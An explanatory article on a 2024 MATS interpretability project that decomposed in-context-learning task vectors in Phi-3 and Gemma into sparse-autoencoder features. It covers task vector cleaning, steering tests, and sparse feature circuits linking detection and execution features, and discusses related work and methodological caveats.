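# The 2024 MATS project on sparse-autoencoder features for in-context learning in Gemma

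## The project and the ideas it built on

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In the summer of 2024, a small team in this field studied a vector inside a language model that carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The team broke this vector into simpler pieces with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They worked first on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and then on Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google.

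The project was part of MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Its summer 2024 cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, with a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California. Neel Nanda mentored one stream of the cohort with help from Arthur Conmy. Both did interpretability research at Google DeepMind. The work came out of the research sprint in Nanda's training programme. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, candidates in a later cohort worked in pairs for two full-time weeks during the sprint, and their results largely decided who went on to the research phase. The 2024 rules may have differed in detail.

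On 12 August 2024 Dmitrii Kharlapenko published *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* on the AI Alignment Forum, with Nanda, Conmy and a co-author who writes as neverix. The team then moved from single features to circuits, the connected sets of internal components that account for a behaviour. They took an early version of that work to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The full paper, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, appeared in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its authors are Kharlapenko of ETH Zurich and Stepan Shabalin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who contributed equally, followed by Fazl Barez of Oxford, Conmy and Nanda. The proceedings entry omits Barez.

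### In-context learning and the residual stream

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task by following examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow", even though the prompt never names the task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change in the process, so whatever it has picked up about the task from the examples must be in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

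A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

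Here m_ℓ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time, and a_ℓj is the output of attention head j, which brings in information from other positions. Later layers can use the results of earlier layers only through the stream, which is why Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call it a bottleneck in *Gemma Scope*. Because each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can also add a vector at any layer and observe how the model's output changes, a method known as steering.

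At the last arrow of the antonym prompt, the model has to produce "slow". By some layer, the residual stream at that arrow must therefore reflect both the query ("fast") and the task (give the opposite). In 2023, two groups independently asked whether the task could be represented separately from the query.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave the model a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Plum", and copied the residual stream at the final arrow after some middle layer L. They used a dummy query to keep the real query out of the vector. They then ran the model on a zero-shot prompt, with a new query and an arrow but no demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's vector at layer L with the copy. If the model still did the task, the copied vector must have encoded the task.

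Across 18 tasks and seven open models, from Pythia 2.8B to LLaMA 30B, the transplanted vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without it, the zero-shot prompt reached only 10–20%. In a harder test, the prompt kept its demonstrations, but they contradicted the vector. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense and the vector came from a present-to-gerund prompt, LLaMA gave the gerund 95% of the time. When the prompt showed "next letter" and the vector came from "to uppercase", it followed the vector 77% of the time. The vector could therefore override examples in the prompt as well as substitute for missing ones. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they left open how the model forms and uses the vector.

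Todd and colleagues first tried a slightly different method. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts for one task, so that the effects of particular words would tend to cancel out, and added the average to a zero-shot prompt instead of overwriting anything. For antonyms at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, this gave 24.3% accuracy. To do better, they looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran prompts with shuffled answers, from which the task is hard to infer, replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They then summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function vector.

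The function vector worked much better than the averaged stream. On six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples, zero-shot accuracy was 5.5% with nothing added, 9.5% with the averaged stream at layer 9, and 57.5% with the function vector. The function vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J supplied an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

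The MATS team used the simpler method. They averaged the residual stream at the "→" tokens over many prompts for one task, then added the resulting task vector at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt. This vector closely resembles the averaged stream that did poorly in GPT-J, not the sum over selected heads. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a task vector properly formed only if inserting it beats the zero-shot score and comes close to in-context performance, and GPT-J's 9.5% clearly fails the second condition. That figure doesn't apply directly to the MATS vectors, because the effect depends heavily on the layer, which the MATS team chose to suit each model (layer 12 of 18 in Gemma 1 2B). They also measured loss, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, while Todd and colleagues counted correct answers. Still, an average of this kind may contain a good deal besides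 the task, such as whatever all arrow prompts have in common, which is one reason to break it into its components.

### What one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later conjectured in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. This conjecture implies a limit on what the vector can do.

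They derive the limit in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Write the example inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the example outputs as the columns of Y. Up to scale, the simplified model answers a query x with W′x, where W′ = Y Xᵀ. This is a sum of one term per example. A task vector supplies only one blended example, with blending weights β, so the matrix shrinks to

W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

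The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span. This matrix has rank one because its output is a multiple of the vector Yβ for every query. A high-rank mapping has outputs that span many independent directions, so no single blended example can reproduce it.

To test this in a real model, Dong and colleagues built tasks that run both ways at once, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C". They proved that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if x = y or x = −y. On LLaMA 7B with ten examples, a task vector scored 0.91 on lower to upper case and 0.99 on upper to lower. On the two-way version, ordinary in-context learning still scored 1.00, but the task vector fell to 0.55 because the model produced the right letter with the correct case at about chance level. The exceptions were copying (0.98) and antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with the examples present). The proof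 allows copying, where x = y, and also allows antonyms if an antonym counts as a kind of sign flip.

The failure of task vectors on two-way tasks seems well supported for letter case. It is less clear for translation, where in-context learning also struggled (0.54 for English and French, against 0.35 for the vector). Taken literally, the linear model also rules out one-way capitalisation, because a rank-one matrix cannot produce 26 different answers for 26 letters, yet task vectors do this well. Real models have non-linear layers and have already learned the alphabet. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a limit exists than the algebra is for its exact cause.

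The limit mostly defines the scope of the MATS project. All of the project's tasks run in one direction, with English to Spanish and Spanish to English as separate tasks, and single vectors do well on tasks of this kind. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the task-vector setting as only a subset of how people use in-context learning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A task vector works, but its entries mean nothing to a human reader. An SAE is a tool for translating such a vector into parts that might. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x with n entries into a longer list f(x) of M numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues:

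f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, a set of M directions in the model's activation space, where M is much larger than n. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. A feature is one of these directions together with the number that measures how active it is on a given input.

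With so many directions available, there are endless ways to add up to the same x. Training therefore includes a penalty that favours short sums. In the early form the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

where ‖f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. This L1 penalty has a side effect: it pushes down every activation, including those that ought to be large. Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce the problem by splitting the encoder, so that one branch settles whether a feature is on and another how strongly. The SAEs in Gemma Scope use a learned threshold for each feature instead, and an L0 penalty, which simply counts the active features.

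Lieberum and colleagues pointed to several lines of evidence that much of a model's internal activity is a sparse sum of vectors, each with its own meaning. A model may represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, in which case the concepts overlap and single coordinates are hard to interpret. If activity does have this structure, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time should find the model's own meaningful directions without a human specifying them. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also called the approach promising. *Gemma Scope* listed fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents among the hoped-for uses.

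The same authors called SAEs an immature technique with no agreed measure of quality. They used the word "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned, to distinguish it from a concept that the model really uses. In 2024, researchers hoped that the two coincided, but later comparisons with simpler methods have weakened that hope.

### The question and the materials

Conmy and Nanda had already tried SAEs on similar vectors. In a Google DeepMind research update, they decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For anger, they found a single feature that improved on the original vector. They could partly interpret the wedding vector, but the SAE's reconstruction of it steered slightly worse than the original.

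The MATS team asked which features make up a task vector in in-context learning. For antonyms, the answer could be as simple as one feature for "an opposite comes next", or as hard to interpret as dozens of features with no visible link to opposites. The team needed a new method, task vector cleaning, to get a readable answer. Using it, they found one kind of feature that is active just before the answer and another that is active on the token that completes an example.

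The team trained its own gated SAEs. For Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the training text was generated by the model itself and included many maths problems written as chats between a user and an assistant. For Gemma 1 2B, the team used FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and trained three networks for each of the 18 layers: an SAE on the residual stream, an SAE on the attention output, and a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each run took about three hours and covered about 150 million tokens, a modest number compared with the 4 to 16 billion that Google DeepMind used for each Gemma Scope SAE. The team didn't choose either corpus to suit its arrow prompts, so a feature that matters on "hot → cold" is unlikely to be an artefact of training on that format. However, a task that seldom occurs in web text may have no feature of its own.

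The tasks were simple ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues list 23, most of which they took from the data of Todd and colleagues:

- eight about facts, such as a country's capital, a person's profession or a footballer's position
- six translation tasks, between English and each of French, Spanish and Italian
- five on word forms, such as singular to plural or present tense to gerund
- antonyms
- three that pick an element out of a four-item list, which the team added

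Lieberum and colleagues had listed in-context learning among the mysteries that a full set of SAEs might help solve. But Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, the generation after the model the team studied, and they did not use it for the 2024 post. They first used it in the 2025 paper, to extend task vector cleaning to Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

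## Breaking a task vector into a few features

The MATS team first tried to decompose task vectors by passing them through an SAE's encoder. They tested this in Phi-3 Mini on antonyms and English-to-Spanish word translation. They used the decoder to rebuild each task vector from the encoder's features, added the rebuilt vector at the arrow in zero-shot prompts, and compared the resulting loss with the loss from the original vector.

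The rebuilt vector did much worse. According to *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, it kept some of the effect on antonyms and almost none of the effect on translation, and the team's other tasks gave similar results. The features were also hard to interpret. Of the roughly 100 that were active, a few had a visible link to opposites. One was most active on text about "50 successful employees and 50 unsuccessful" ones, and another, number 47882 in the dictionary, on a line of code that defines "likes" and then "hates". But most of the active features either were dense, meaning active on a large share of all tokens, or responded to repeated patterns.

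### Why an average is hard to decompose

An SAE reconstructs even ordinary activations with some error, and averaging makes its job harder. Take an invented case in which a task vector is the average of 16 activations. Each activation is a sum of 50 features. Ten of these are the same every time, and the other 40 never recur. The average then contains

10 + 16 × 40 = 650

active features. The ten shared features keep their full weight, while each of the other 640 shrinks to a sixteenth. The SAE has learned to handle inputs made of about 50 features at normal strength, and now it receives ten of those and a haze of 640 weak ones. Most of the haze probably falls below the encoder's threshold, which would explain why the team saw about 100 features and not many more, but whatever those features contributed together is then lost. Nor do the ten shared features have to concern the task, since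 some may reflect only the arrow format.

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) set out to explain results including the team's. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer, they subtracted the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one. They then passed the steering vector and a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope SAE. The two decompositions were almost identical. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the second strongest had 36.34 and 35.94.

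The SAE's feature activations came mostly from its encoder bias, the constant b_enc that it adds for every input. Ordinary activations contain a large component that doesn't depend on the prompt. This component is very negative in the direction of the strongest feature, and the SAE had learned a bias of 86.20 to offset it. Subtracting one activation from another removes the component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the component.

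Mayne and colleagues also pointed out that an SAE cannot assign negative weights. A difference between activations should have negative weights for features that are stronger on the subtracted prompts. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were of this kind. An SAE can only assign them a weight of zero, and it may also assign a spurious positive weight to another feature that points the opposite way.

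The project's task vectors are plain averages, not differences, and this changes a good deal. Up to its threshold the encoder is linear, so for N activations x_i with average x̄,

W_enc x̄ + b_enc = (1/N) Σ_i (W_enc x_i + b_enc)

So before the threshold is applied, each feature's value on the task vector is its average value over the arrows. The constant component is still present and the bias offsets it as intended, so the zero-vector result doesn't carry over. The remaining objection is weaker. An average mixes many activations and resembles none of them, which is the reason Kharlapenko and colleagues give in the 2025 paper. Describing the task vector doesn't require negative weights either, since averaging sums with non-negative weights gives another sum with non-negative weights.

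Using the task vector may require negative weights, however. The team added the vector to an arrow token that already had active features. If the examples in a real prompt switch one of those features off, an added vector can imitate this only by giving that feature a negative weight. Mayne and colleagues consider this sign problem more fundamental than the mismatch of inputs, and note that alternatives to direct encoding must still solve it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training an SAE on steering vectors, but its weights are still non-negative.

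### Gradient pursuit

The team's next attempt kept the SAE's dictionary and threw away its encoder. Lewis Smith had described this approach a few months earlier in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The aim is to find non-negative weights w_i, at most k of them above zero, that bring the sum Σ w_i d_i of dictionary directions d_i as close as possible to a given vector v. Finding the best answer is computationally intractable, so gradient pursuit builds a good one greedily:

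1. Compute the remainder r = v − Σ w_i d_i, the part of v not yet accounted for.
2. Add to the chosen set the direction with the largest inner product with r.
3. Adjust the weights of all chosen features together, by a gradient step whose length reduces the error most, and set any negative weight to zero.
4. Repeat until there have been k rounds.

Encoder bias cannot distort the result of gradient pursuit, but the method's criterion, closeness to the task vector, causes a problem. In some of the team's examples, the 30 or so largest components of that vector were dense features, which the algorithm picks first. With the team's target of 40 features, that left about ten for everything else, including the task.

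In the 2025 paper, the team tried again on Gemma 1 2B with targets of 5 and 20 features, but could not find a short list that also had a strong effect on the loss. The method can work for other steering vectors. In a follow-up post, the team used gradient pursuit to rebuild a refusal direction in Phi-3 from two features, though they found no sparse combination that reproduced sycophancy steering in Gemma.

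### Task vector cleaning

For a task vector there is a better criterion than distance, because one can measure directly whether the vector makes the model do the task. The loss on the right answer varies smoothly with the vector, and so with the weights of the features that make it up. Gradient descent can therefore tune those weights while the language model and the dictionary stay fixed. Task vector cleaning does this as follows:

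1. Average the arrow activations over 16 prompts with 16 examples each, and encode the average. The encoder's output gives the starting weights θ.
2. Decode θ into a vector, add it at the arrow of 24 zero-shot prompts, and compute the loss on the answers.
3. Change θ so as to reduce L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁, where L_NLL is that loss and λ‖θ‖₁ is an L1 penalty like the one in SAE training, with λ as the price of weight.
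4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 rounds, then measure the loss on 24 other word pairs.

On Gemma 1 2B this takes 100 to 200 rounds, or about 40 seconds.

Suppose λ = 0.01, so a feature of weight 2 adds a penalty of 0.02 to the total. If removing the feature would raise the loss by only 0.005, the total would fall by 0.015, so the feature is removed. If removing it would raise the loss by 0.6, it stays. In practice the weights change gradually, and a feature's weight increases as long as each extra unit lowers the loss by more than 0.01. Cleaning therefore removes some features and strengthens the rest. Relevance to the task matters only through the loss, so cleaning will remove a feature that fits the task perfectly but has no effect on the answer, and keep a dense feature that helps the model produce the answer.

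The method failed when the team started from random weights instead of the encoder's list. Starting from that list limits the search to its 10 to 100 features, so cleaning cannot add a feature that the encoder missed.

In Phi-3, cleaning reduced the list from about 100 features to between 8 and 15, and the team judged a large portion of these to be related to the task. Some dense features survived, and removing them hurt performance significantly. The cleaned vectors gave a lower loss than the originals and, to the team's surprise, worked at much earlier layers. In Gemma 1 2B, cleaning left 5 to 15 features at layer 12 for most tasks, with a loss no higher than the original vector's. The reduction was smaller than in Phi-3 because the encoder's initial list was shorter, which Kharlapenko and colleagues put at more than ten features on average.

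For the 2025 paper, the team varied λ across Phi-3, Gemma 1 2B, Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 2 9B. With λ between 0.001 and 0.025, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features with little change in the effect on loss, and it beat gradient pursuit almost every time. It also worked better with SAEs that allow more active features per token. Smith had seen the same with gradient pursuit in a one-layer model, where the dictionary of an SAE with 99 active features gave the best results even when he used far fewer features. The cut of about 90% in Phi-3 is therefore the high end of what the method achieves, and 50–80% is the better-supported figure.

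The team also tested a cleaned vector for translating single words from English to Spanish on whole sentences, which they hadn't tuned it for. The loss was 18.125 with the original vector and 14.68 with the cleaned one. If these are totals for a sentence, the cleaned vector made the reference translation about 31 times as probable (e^3.445 ≈ 31), but its probability was still less than one in a million. The lower loss suggests that cleaning did more than fit the 24 training words. It doesn't show that either vector can translate sentences, and the post doesn't include the unsteered model's loss for comparison.

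### What the lower loss can show

Cleaning minimises the loss that the team then used to judge the result. Testing on held-out word pairs can show whether the vector only fits the training pairs, but not whether it works the way examples in a prompt do.

Later work shows that a lower loss proves little here. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector by gradient descent to make the right answers probable, without using extraction or SAEs. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vector reached an average accuracy of 83.49% on seven datasets, compared with 37.80% for a vector extracted in the manner of Hendel and colleagues and slightly under 80% for ordinary in-context learning. Trained vectors did especially well at early layers. The MATS team was impressed by the lower loss of cleaned vectors in Phi-3 and by their performance at early layers,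 but one would expect both from training any vector. Cleaning also produces a short list of features, but the loss alone can't confirm that the list is right.

A trained vector can also succeed by making the right kind of answer more likely. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one true-or-false dataset to six other tasks. It scored 46.21% on the task that used the same answer words and close to zero on the other five.

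*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found a similar inflation in distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction in a model's activations and copies only the part along that direction from one run into another. The MATS post likens cleaning to the one-dimensional form of this search. In a sentiment task on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the part along the trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and an objective that rewards larger effects will select such parts. When they changed the objective to target the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

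The proof doesn't directly apply to cleaning, because cleaning doesn't copy activations between runs and SAE directions aren't perpendicular. The warning still seems to apply to Phi-3, where cleaned vectors outperform the originals. It applies less to Gemma 1 2B, where the two perform about equally up to layer 14 in the 2025 averages.

The team saw this difficulty themselves. They rated the method's faithfulness to the original behaviour or task vector as "low" (in the everyday sense of resemblance, not the circuit score of the 2025 paper), and they warned of a possible interpretability illusion. The illusion comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who studied what happens when researchers copy one direction of an activation between prompts. Suppose that one direction differs between two prompts but has no influence on the output. Call it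 disconnected. Suppose that another direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so that it plays no part in how the model tells them apart. Call it dormant. Now combine them:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

If the prompts differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, copying the value along v from one prompt to the other adds Δ/2 along the dormant direction. The output then changes as if v carried the concept, although the model never used v for that purpose. Makelov and colleagues argued that this effect is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP layer. Other researchers have disputed their interpretation of the dormant pathway.

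During cleaning, gradient descent sets the weights freely, so it could increase the weight of a feature that plays little part in real in-context learning but changes the answer when it is strong enough. Starting from the encoder's list reduces this risk somewhat, because every feature on it was present in the average over real prompts. It does not stop gradient descent from giving a feature a weight far above any that occurs in those prompts.

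### The layer-4 test

The team looked for evidence that cleaned vectors use the model's own mechanisms. Cleaned vectors from early layers worked, but their features were hard to interpret. So the team cleaned a task vector at layer 4 of Phi-3, inserted it there, ran the model, and decomposed the resulting vector at layer 18. It shared many features with an ordinary layer-18 task vector, and the team reported that task-related features had gained relative weight. They concluded that the method may exploit the model's internal way of forming task vectors and not just find "some fine-tuning that works".

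A footnote lists the top 25 features in each case, and 15 appear in both lists. The antonym-related feature 21885 rises from 24th place to 14th, which fits the team's account if the order reflects strength. But feature 47882, for "likes" and "hates", is 14th in the first list and missing from the second.

Some of the 15 matches may have nothing to do with antonyms, since dense features and features for the arrow format should appear at any arrow, whatever vector the team inserted. Such features could help explain why there are far more matches than chance would give in a dictionary of over 48,000 features. The post doesn't include a list for an unsteered prompt or for another task's vector, so readers can't tell how many of the 15 concern antonyms.

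Yang and colleagues also suggest a different reading of the test. In their experiments, trained vectors inserted at early layers pointed in directions unrelated to the task, and the following layers rotated them towards the answer words. If this happens generally, any early vector that lowers the loss will have produced task-related activity by layer 18. The test would then support the claim that a cleaned vector acts through the model's later layers, but not the claim that it enters them in the same way as the examples in a prompt. Running a freely trained layer-4 vector through the same procedure would help to separate these two claims.

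### Checks that were proposed

*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* ends by proposing a test for the illusion in which researchers would pick the interpretable features by hand, tune only their weights, and measure the resulting vector's loss. If the loss were close to the cleaned vector's, the interpretable features would account for the effect, while a much higher loss would mean that the effect depends on features nobody can interpret.

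The 2025 paper doesn't report this experiment. It compares cleaning with the original task vector, the plain SAE reconstruction and the two versions of gradient pursuit, and it tests features one at a time, which answers a different question. In the closest earlier result, Conmy and Nanda decomposed their wedding vector for GPT-2 XL and kept only the features they could interpret, which made the vector much worse. Google DeepMind reported that part of what was missing was a handful of features that the original vector subtracts, so negative weights were again a problem. However, Conmy and Nanda didn't retune the weights of the features they kept, so this wasn't quite the check that the MATS team had in mind.

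A reader of the post asked for a comparison with another method, which averages the activations from prompts in the same format but with randomly matched pairs, then subtracts this average from the task vector before decomposing it. The subtraction should remove whatever comes from the arrows and the repetition, so it might achieve much of what cleaning does without any training on the loss. The 2025 paper doesn't include this baseline either. The method would need some care because the subtraction turns the task vector into a difference, and an SAE's decomposition of such a vector mainly reflects the SAE's own bias. Mayne and colleagues suggest a solution for steering vectors that would also work here, which is to encode the two sets of activations separately and subtract the resulting lists of features, keeping the negative weights.

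## Tests of what the features do inside the model

The MATS team wanted to find out what the features that remained after cleaning do when a model learns from examples in a real prompt. They looked at the text on which each feature is active, added and subtracted single features, and then traced the connections between features.

### When the features are active

The team ran Gemma 1 2B over FineWeb, the SAEs' training text, and collected passages that activated each feature to different degrees. Among the layer 12 features kept after cleaning, they found a class they named task-execution features. These are active on ordinary text containing an instance of the task, and their activation peaks on the token just before the one that completes it. In "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active on "and", before the model has processed "cold". Real passages that activate this feature, number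 11618, include "between fresh and traditional" and "both tropical and temperate waters". Feature 5579, for translation into English, is active just before the English translation of a foreign phrase, as after "la ciudad dorada".

Task-detection features are active on the token that completes an instance of the task. The antonym detector, feature 11050 at layer 11, is active on the second half of pairs like "Soluble Fiber" and "Insoluble Fiber". The team first found such features with an early version of their circuit search, then showed that cleaning could often find them too. To do this, they averaged the residual stream at the output tokens instead of the arrows, and added the result at the "Y" of a meaningless example, "X → Y", placed before the query. The cleaned average often had a useful effect, while the raw average usually had none.

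In arrow prompts, the two classes of features are active mostly on different tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues summed each feature's activation over each type of token and averaged the shares across tasks. Arrows accounted for 89.80% of the activation of execution features, and outputs for 6.46%. For detection features, outputs accounted for 96.76% and arrows for almost none. The search produced some of this separation, because the team looked for execution features at arrows and for detection features at outputs. But the features they found could also have been active on other tokens, and mostly weren't.

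The names suggest a closer match between features and tasks than the examples support. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* describes three cases:

- The execution feature for turning present-tense verbs into the past is active wherever a past-tense verb is due, with no present-tense partner needed. The text that the team searched may not have contained any such pairs.
- A detection feature for the country-to-capital task is active on capitals even when the text doesn't mention the country.
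- Feature 13458, whose top passages have job titles after names, lowers the loss on several tasks that lead from a person to some property of that person.

These features seem to encode what kind of word should come next, or has just appeared, rather than the mapping from input to output. The post describes the capital task as "predict the most appropriate capital in this context". If that is right, the model must use some other mechanism to get the particular capital from the query.

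Some tasks in Gemma 1 2B had several narrow detection features instead of a single general one. For example, there was a feature for journalism rather than one for professions. The team attributed this to the limited capacity of their SAEs.

### Steering with one feature

Activity on the right tokens shows only a correlation, so the team tested for a causal effect by adding one feature's direction, at a fixed scale of 20, to the arrow of a zero-shot prompt. Most tasks had one feature that strongly lowered their loss. The features of other tasks had no effect or raised the loss, by up to 3.5 times its unsteered value.

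Translations from English were the exception, since they shared a single "English to foreign language" feature. The cleaned vectors also contained features that are active on foreign text, which the team believes encode the target language. If so, at least some of them must be specific to particular languages, because a feature that is active on all foreign text could not distinguish Spanish from Italian. Swapping those features and checking whether the answers change language would test this directly.

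Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the experiment at a scale of 15, with 32 word pairs per task, and reported the same pattern. Their main chart makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. For each task, they rescaled the effects so that the best feature scores 1 and the worst 0, set everything below 0.2 to zero, and left out features with little effect on any task. The best feature for a task therefore scores 1 whether it recovers most of the task vector's effect or very little. In the unscaled version, each task vector generally contains a few features that help its own task, along with others whose effects are weaker and less specific, so it is safer to say that a task has a few such features than that it has one.

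Steering in Gemma 2 2B was about as specific, although no single scale suited all features. For each feature, the team tried scales from 30 to 300 and kept the one that helped any one task most. The team also ran a version of the test on detection features in Gemma 1 2B, adding them to the output of a fake example. Most of these features helped one task or a group of similar tasks.

These results show that a feature can make the model do a task, but not that the model depends on the feature when real examples are present. To test this, the team tried negative steering. They took prompts with 32 examples and subtracted a feature's direction at every arrow at once. They measured accuracy instead of loss because a large enough disturbance can raise the loss without limit. For each feature, they chose a scale that cut accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task.

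Subtracting some execution features damaged the expected tasks. Overall, though, the effects were much less specific than in positive steering, and subtracting features with no link to any particular task also did substantial harm. This may be partly because an SAE feature's activation never falls below zero, so subtracting more than its current activation puts the model in a state that ordinary prompts probably never produce. The team concluded that steering alone may not be enough to analyse in-context learning, and that this strengthened the case for studying circuits.

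### Sparse feature circuits

The team took its circuit method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The method treats SAE features as parts of the model's computation. At each layer, the activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the SAE failed to capture. Each feature and each error term is a node, and the aim is to find the nodes that matter for one behaviour.

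The importance of a node a is its indirect effect on a metric m, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

IE(a) = m(x | a set to a′) − m(x)

Here a′ is the node's value on a contrasting prompt ("The teachers" instead of "The teacher"), or simply zero. Measuring this one node at a time would take far too long with tens of thousands of features per layer. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric:

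IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the log-probability of the right answer. Setting the feature to zero should then lower that log-probability by 1.2. This estimate is inaccurate when the metric doesn't change linearly with the activation. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was too low for some nodes in early layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points between a and a′.

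They then kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit C and computed its faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The three values of m come from the full model M, the model with only the circuit's nodes working, and the model with none of them working. On subject–verb agreement, 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's, far fewer than were needed when the nodes were neurons. Removing only a few nodes destroyed the performance.

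Kharlapenko and colleagues made three main changes to suit in-context learning in Gemma 1 2B:

- They gave each feature a separate node for each type of token (arrow, output, input and so on) and combined its effects over all tokens of that type. A feature can then belong to the circuit at arrows but not at outputs.
- They measured the loss on every answer in the prompt except the first. With only the last answer, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative estimated effects on the other pairs. Circuits that merely copy from a repetitive prompt were a likely part of the cause.
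- They switched nodes off by setting them to zero, where Marks and colleagues had used a node's average value, because most SAE features are at zero most of the time.

With these changes, circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on prompts that the team had not used to find them. The team also had to remove several hundred features before performance fell to a similar degree. This contrast with subject–verb agreement suggests that many features contribute to the task or can replace one another, and the team often saw several competing execution and detection features for one task. When they switched off nodes only in layers 11 and 12, about 10 to 60 nodes were enough for a faithfulness of 0.6, but this is a much easier test because all the other layers run normally.

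The circuits also leave out more than half of the model. The team searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, numbered from zero, partly because earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and partly because the estimates there were poor. When the team switched nodes off one by one and compared the true effects with the estimates, the correlation was low before layer 6. For attention outputs and transcoders, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. The links between detection features at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12 run through these two kinds of node, at the edge of the range where the estimates are usable.

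The team named SAE quality, task difficulty and the grouping by token type as possible causes. The estimate itself may also be a cause, because their pseudocode uses a single slope rather than the ten-point average that helped Marks and colleagues in early layers.

The circuits were specific to their tasks. For each task, the team removed the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured the damage to every other task. Most of the damage was to the target task, except in closely related pairs, such as different translations, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language. This is better evidence of specificity than negative steering, because the team set nodes to zero instead of pushing them past zero, and did so only at the relevant type of token.

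### From detection to execution

The 2024 post ended with three open questions: how detection features form, how they give rise to execution features, and how execution features shape what the model does next. The team took up the second question. They expected that mechanism to be common to most tasks, while the answers to the other two would probably vary by task.

Kharlapenko and colleagues published an antonym circuit in which feature 11050 at the output tokens connects through a single attention feature to execution features at the arrow tokens. To test such links directly, they chose the strongest detection feature and the strongest execution feature for each task, removed the detection feature's direction while holding the attention patterns fixed, and measured how far the execution feature's activation fell. It fell substantially for most tasks. Removing the detection feature of one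 translation task also weakened the execution features of others, so these tasks appear to share circuitry.

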